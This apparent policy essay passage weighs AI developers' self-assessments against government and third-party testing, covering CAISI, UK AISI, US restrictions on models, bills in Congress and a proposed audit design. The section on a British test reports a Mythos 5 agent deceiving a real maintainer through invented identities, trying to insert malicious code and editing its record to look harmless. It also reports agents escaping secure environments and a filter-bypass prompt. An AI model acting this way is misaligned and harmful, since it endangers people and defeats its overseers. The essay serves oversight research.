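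Random back-checks, as a remedy for false reporting, carry over fairly well to AI. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could check only a sample. There are so few leading AI developers that an outsider could repeat some tests on every major model. If a developer runs 50 tests on a model and misreports five, an outsider who repeats ten at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five.

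For AI, a mismatch between a developer's result and an outside tester's would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same technology. METR and Anthropic got very different scores for the same Claude model, with no sign that either had lied. Regulators would need to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the model version before they could punish a developer for such a gap. Even then, as with Volkswagen, repeating a test that can't reveal the danger would only confirm the wrong answer, so outsiders also need freedom to run different tests.

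**Independent payment** is harder to arrange. Most AI developers use their own staff for the main tests, as Boeing did, and outside testers usually need the developer's permission to access a model. A central fund could pay the testers, but they would still have a reason to please the company if it could refuse them access next time. Gujarat's random assignment also relied on having many auditors, with 42 firms working in the first year. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a regulator would have few to choose from.

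**Penalties for concealment** require only a law and a regulator willing to enforce it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a tiny fraction of what Volkswagen paid. A larger fine would discourage lying, but it wouldn't encourage developers to look for new dangers and might even lead some to test less.

A regulator can reduce that temptation by making certain tests compulsory. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment that provides some support for compulsory reporting. Participants did a production task and reported their own accidents. Many were dishonest, but participants reported accidents more often when reporting was compulsory than when it was voluntary. They had far less at stake than a company with a product to launch, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

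**Leniency for disclosure** may suit AI better than it suits pollution. A factory that reports an illegal discharge has already broken the law, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability before release usually hasn't. A regulator could therefore promise not to penalise the discovery but still punish a company that hid it or released the model without safeguards. The EPA's exclusion of serious harm would be a poor model for AI, because regulators most need to hear about the most serious findings. Leniency would be harder to justify after an accident like the Hugging Face breach, because the victim may deserve compensation.

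Regulators would also struggle to decide which AI developers to trust. Self-policing worked at American facilities with clean records, and the EPA could judge those records partly from years of inspections. An AI developer's record consists mostly of what the company has published about itself. If regulators relaxed their scrutiny on that basis, they would be rewarding good reports, which don't necessarily indicate good conduct.

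The nuclear institute had few members, which made it easier for them to watch one another, and the small number of AI developers is a similar advantage. An accident at one nuclear plant would have damaged every member, and AI companies share that interest in avoiding a disaster. But regulation had limited competition between nuclear companies, while AI developers are racing one another, and no Western regulator can refuse them permission to launch.

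### The case against the comparison

These cases may have little relevance to AI, because their main problem was dishonesty. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, and Volkswagen knew what its cars emitted, but AI developers often don't know what their models can do. If that ignorance causes most of the misses in AI, better incentives like Gujarat's could make every developer report honestly and still leave most of the danger undiscovered, because nobody has invented the tests needed to find it.

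This objection is serious, but ignorance doesn't explain every failure in AI. OpenAI's staff had noticed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, so some of the vital information was already inside the company, as it was at Boeing. Incentives can also reward discovery, not just honesty. Gujarat's bonus paid auditors for matching a second measurement, whereas an AI regulator could pay testers for finding dangers that the developer had missed.

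The lack of a track record is a harder difference to overcome. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 audit readings to judge whether a reform worked. Nobody can run such a trial on AI catastrophes, and a few years without one would prove little. The 737 MAX flew passengers for well over a year before its first crash. A weak system of checks with a 5% chance of letting through a catastrophe each year would still have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting through its first five years without one.

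The other industries could also correct some of their mistakes. Regulators grounded the MAX, and Volkswagen bought back or repaired many of its cars. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a check that finds the danger after release, as the road tests did with Volkswagen, comes too late.

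## Does testing by governments and outside auditors catch more?

Outside testers sometimes catch things that developers miss, especially if they can switch off a model's safeguards and design their own tests. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 would try to deceive real people to finish a hacking exercise. More often, outsiders have confirmed what the developer had already reported. They can test only the models that companies and governments let them have. The US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, but neither decision seems to have resulted from a government test that found a dangerous capability.

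### Models that both sides have tested

There are few public examples of a developer and an outsider testing the same Western model, partly because outsiders often don't publish results for named models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems and, by design, does not compare developers.

| What outsiders tested | Their access | Compared with the developer's result | Who told the public |
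|---|---|---|---|
| METR: Anthropic's assessment of automated research, August 2026 | Extensive private data | More worrying | METR, though Anthropic kept some forecasts confidential |
| US and British governments and private groups: Fable 5's safeguards, before launch | Thousands of hours, including Anthropic's own testing | Much the same | Anthropic |
| CAISI: Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | The old and new versions | Much the same | Anthropic |
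| CAISI: GPT-5.6, before broad release | Early access, with OpenAI's experts on hand | Not published | An unnamed source, through the press |
| UK AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cyber filters off, open internet | New and more worrying | UK AISI |

METR has twice reached a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic. It got more than double Anthropic's score from the same Claude model on AI research tasks, and in August it thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic believed it had not reached. Anthropic knew about the ability in both cases, but METR's higher estimates matter when a model is close to a threshold.

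The tests of Fable 5 mostly supported the developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

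Within three days of the launch on 9 June, the government learned of a narrower method. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the earlier testers had missed a gap in the filters but not a dangerous capability. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, since the government had just forced its product off the market. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the company fixed the gap.

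UK AISI has also measured how much AI helps beginners, and companies rarely publish this kind of evidence. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote procedures for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading AI model as for those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. A feasible procedure is only a plan, and a beginner might fail to carry it out. Even so, the Future of Life Institute found no comparable company trial of a current flagship model in mid-2026.

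The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to break. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. This makes it more believable when a developer says its safeguards are improving, but readers can't tell from pooled results which company has the weakest safeguards.

### What Mythos 5 did in a British test

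UK AISI made its most striking discovery by accident while comparing two simulated networks. Seven models attacked the networks in a total of 122 runs. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access to download tools. On 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a Mythos 5 agent that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

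Agents took 19 such actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These percentages are rough at best, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. UK AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

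The developers might have seen similar behaviour if they had run the same exercise. Hiscott and colleagues report that by August, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. UK AISI added clear evidence of sustained deception aimed at real people, which nobody had told the agents to attempt. But it discovered this seven weeks after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners.

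The institute had also made mistakes. Some of its instructions misled agents into treating the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the agents' activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its errors. It plans to have METR review what happened. An outside tester runs the same dangerous model as the developer, so it needs an equally secure test environment.

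### A model that passed before an attack

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before the American government allowed its broad release. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach between 8 and 13 July.

The breach came mainly from an unreleased research model and a weak sandbox, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone had asked CAISI to examine either. CAISI may have measured the product's hacking skill accurately, but even a thorough outside test of the product would not have examined the danger inside the company.

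### Access that others can withdraw

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. Many private evaluators get much less access. But the announcement gives no results, and a company that signed voluntarily can presumably stop cooperating.

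After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier and to their safeguards. It also offered technical staff and computing power to help officials test them. This help is useful, but testers who rely on the developer's engineers and computers may find it harder to pursue a line of inquiry the developer dislikes.

Governments can also cut off testers' access. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British testers for the second time in a month. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried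 in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The British testers had shown in July what they could find, but they nearly lost pre-release access for reasons unrelated to their competence.

### The classified tests

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a second route for government testing. Under the order, several departments must develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

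Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form and requiring no licence, but creating a government-managed review period before release. The order gave no specifics on safety testing when Trump signed it, and a critic quoted in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) asked what the government planned to do with a model once it had early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September.

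### Did the US government restrict a model because of a test?

It restricted models from two companies in June 2026, by different means.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The order was binding but came three days after launch. Anthropic traces it to the Amazon researchers' report and wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

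OpenAI received a request instead of an order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch, the government's first such request to an American developer, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it limited the release at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 partners got access first, and each needed the government's approval.

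A test by a private company therefore prompted the first restriction. The second looks more like a precaution taken while officials did more testing. Government tests had a clearer role in ending both restrictions. CAISI examined Fable 5's new filter before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and it tested GPT-5.6 before officials allowed the wider launch. Secret test results may have prompted either restriction, but the companies don't mention any in their accounts.

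### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with law. The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along. Six representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors have since revised it, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

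| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations, with outside audits in the July version | The government | Introduced and later revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government evaluations | The government, whose approval an advanced model would need before release | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The government | Discussion draft; most measures would start 18 months after passage |

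The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Unless Congress acts before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce their bills.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what China's regulator does in practice, because a developer would have to wait for permission. Under a power to suspend, officials have to notice the danger and act first. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

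### Would outside testers be good enough?

A government can pass a licensing law much faster than it can train people to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for American regulation, argues that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models would limit how well a release gate works. A regulator without enough experts would either approve models it had barely examined or hold up harmless ones.

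But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that at this scale government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. If each developer released six major models a year, the government would have about 30 to assess. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, although outsiders don't know how thorough they were.

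Others prefer private auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a collection of endorsements published by Capitol Releases. Competition might attract experts whom a government can't afford. It could also reproduce the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old pollution audits, unless auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Holding auditors accountable for outcomes would work less well for catastrophes, because a careless auditor could work for years without one occurring.

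### Delay and secrecy

Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would practically stop new releases if officials applied the same standard across the industry. It also had to make its filter block harmless programming requests more often. OpenAI objected that the process used for GPT-5.6 keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and said it doesn't want that process to become normal.

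These drawbacks are real, and they are greater for a model that finds flaws so people can fix them. Staged access reduces them, since defenders can use a model while testing continues, as some did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. A fixed deadline would also help. A thirty-day delay is modest for a model that took months to build, but an indefinite one would give companies good reason to oppose the whole system.

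Secrecy makes any delay harder to accept. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know the White House's thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. Only a few companies attended the briefing, so smaller developers may not know what standard they will have to meet.

Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions. A developer could train its model on published questions, and the details of a weapons test might help an attacker, which is why UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests. But neither reason justifies hiding which risks a test covers, who ran it, how long they had and whether the model crossed the threshold. A regulator could publish those facts and show the rest to a court or a congressional committee with security clearance.

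### Political misuse

A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rivals. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models in the summer of 2026. In March of that year, the defence secretary moved to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over safety terms in its contracts. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order with no detailed explanation.

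No public evidence connects the two events, and the government soon restricted OpenAI's model as well. CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5 suggests that technical staff can help resolve a dispute in a company's favour. But a company that isn't given reasons for an order can't easily show that it is unfair, and the public can't tell whether it is justified.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Requiring written reasons, the same thresholds for every developer and a quick appeal to a court would make this power harder to misuse, but an official could still choose tests that a disfavoured company was likely to fail.

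### China's example: power without the right test

CAC officials can test a model before launch and hold it back, which most outside testers in the West can't do. But their list of risks concerns content, and there is no public case of them finding a dangerous capability. More access and power would not help them find one if they spend the test asking about politics.

American officials could make a similar mistake. The June order's classified process measures cyber abilities, so it might well catch the hypothetical Heron. But a model that was very good at virology and mediocre at hacking might never become a "covered frontier model". CAISI could still examine it under its broader agreements, but only if the developer cooperated and someone decided to look.

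UK AISI's July discovery came from an exercise meant to compare two simulated networks. A tester working through a checklist of network attacks might have recorded only how far each agent got. A regulator therefore needs to let its experts investigate surprises, even ones outside the official list.

### A mixed design

Self-assessment has one advantage no outsider can match, because the developer knows how it trained the model, what it tested and where the tests went wrong. A sensible system would use this knowledge and check samples of it rather than repeat everything. No country has yet built the full system described here, though parts of it exist in Europe's code of practice and the American agreements.

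Heron's developer would submit its assessment before staff began using the model widely. The assessment would list every test, including abandoned and failed runs, and give the model version, tools and number of attempts for each. The developer would have to keep the full logs. The law would guarantee assessors access to the same version of Heron with its safeguards removed, so the developer couldn't punish a harsh assessor by refusing access next time.

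The assessors would first repeat a random selection of the tests under the same conditions, to see whether the developer had reported them honestly. They would also read a random sample of the logs. Ten of UK AISI's 122 runs contained actions outside the agents' permitted task, so an assessor who read the logs of 20 runs at random would have had about an 85% chance of coming across at least one. If only one run had contained such an action, the chance would have been 16%. To catch rare behaviour, software has to scan all the logs and pass suspicious ones to experts, as UK AISI did in its investigation.

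Checking samples would not expose Heron's ability to attack water plants if the developer had never tested for it. The assessors would therefore reserve much of their time for their own tests. They might connect Heron to ordinary hacking software, put it in a simulated plant and leave it running for a weekend.

The penalties would have to be larger the more often sampling misses a lie. If a developer hides one bad result among 50 tests and the assessors repeat ten of them, they have a 20% chance of picking the test with the hidden result. A company that gains $200 million by launching on time would need to face a fine of more than $1 billion for honesty to be cheaper. California's maximum penalty is far too low for this, although whistleblowers and preserved logs would raise the chance of discovery.

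If the assessors found that Heron had crossed a threshold, the regulator would have a fixed period to block the release or approve the safeguards. It would give the company written reasons and publish a version of them without the dangerous details. The regulator would have to be able to block the release before the company sold access or posted the weights.

The regulator could also test the assessors by hiding a dangerous ability in some of the models it gives them. If an auditor found seven out of ten such models, the regulator would know roughly how far to trust its next clean report on that kind of danger. No existing auditor's record can provide that information.
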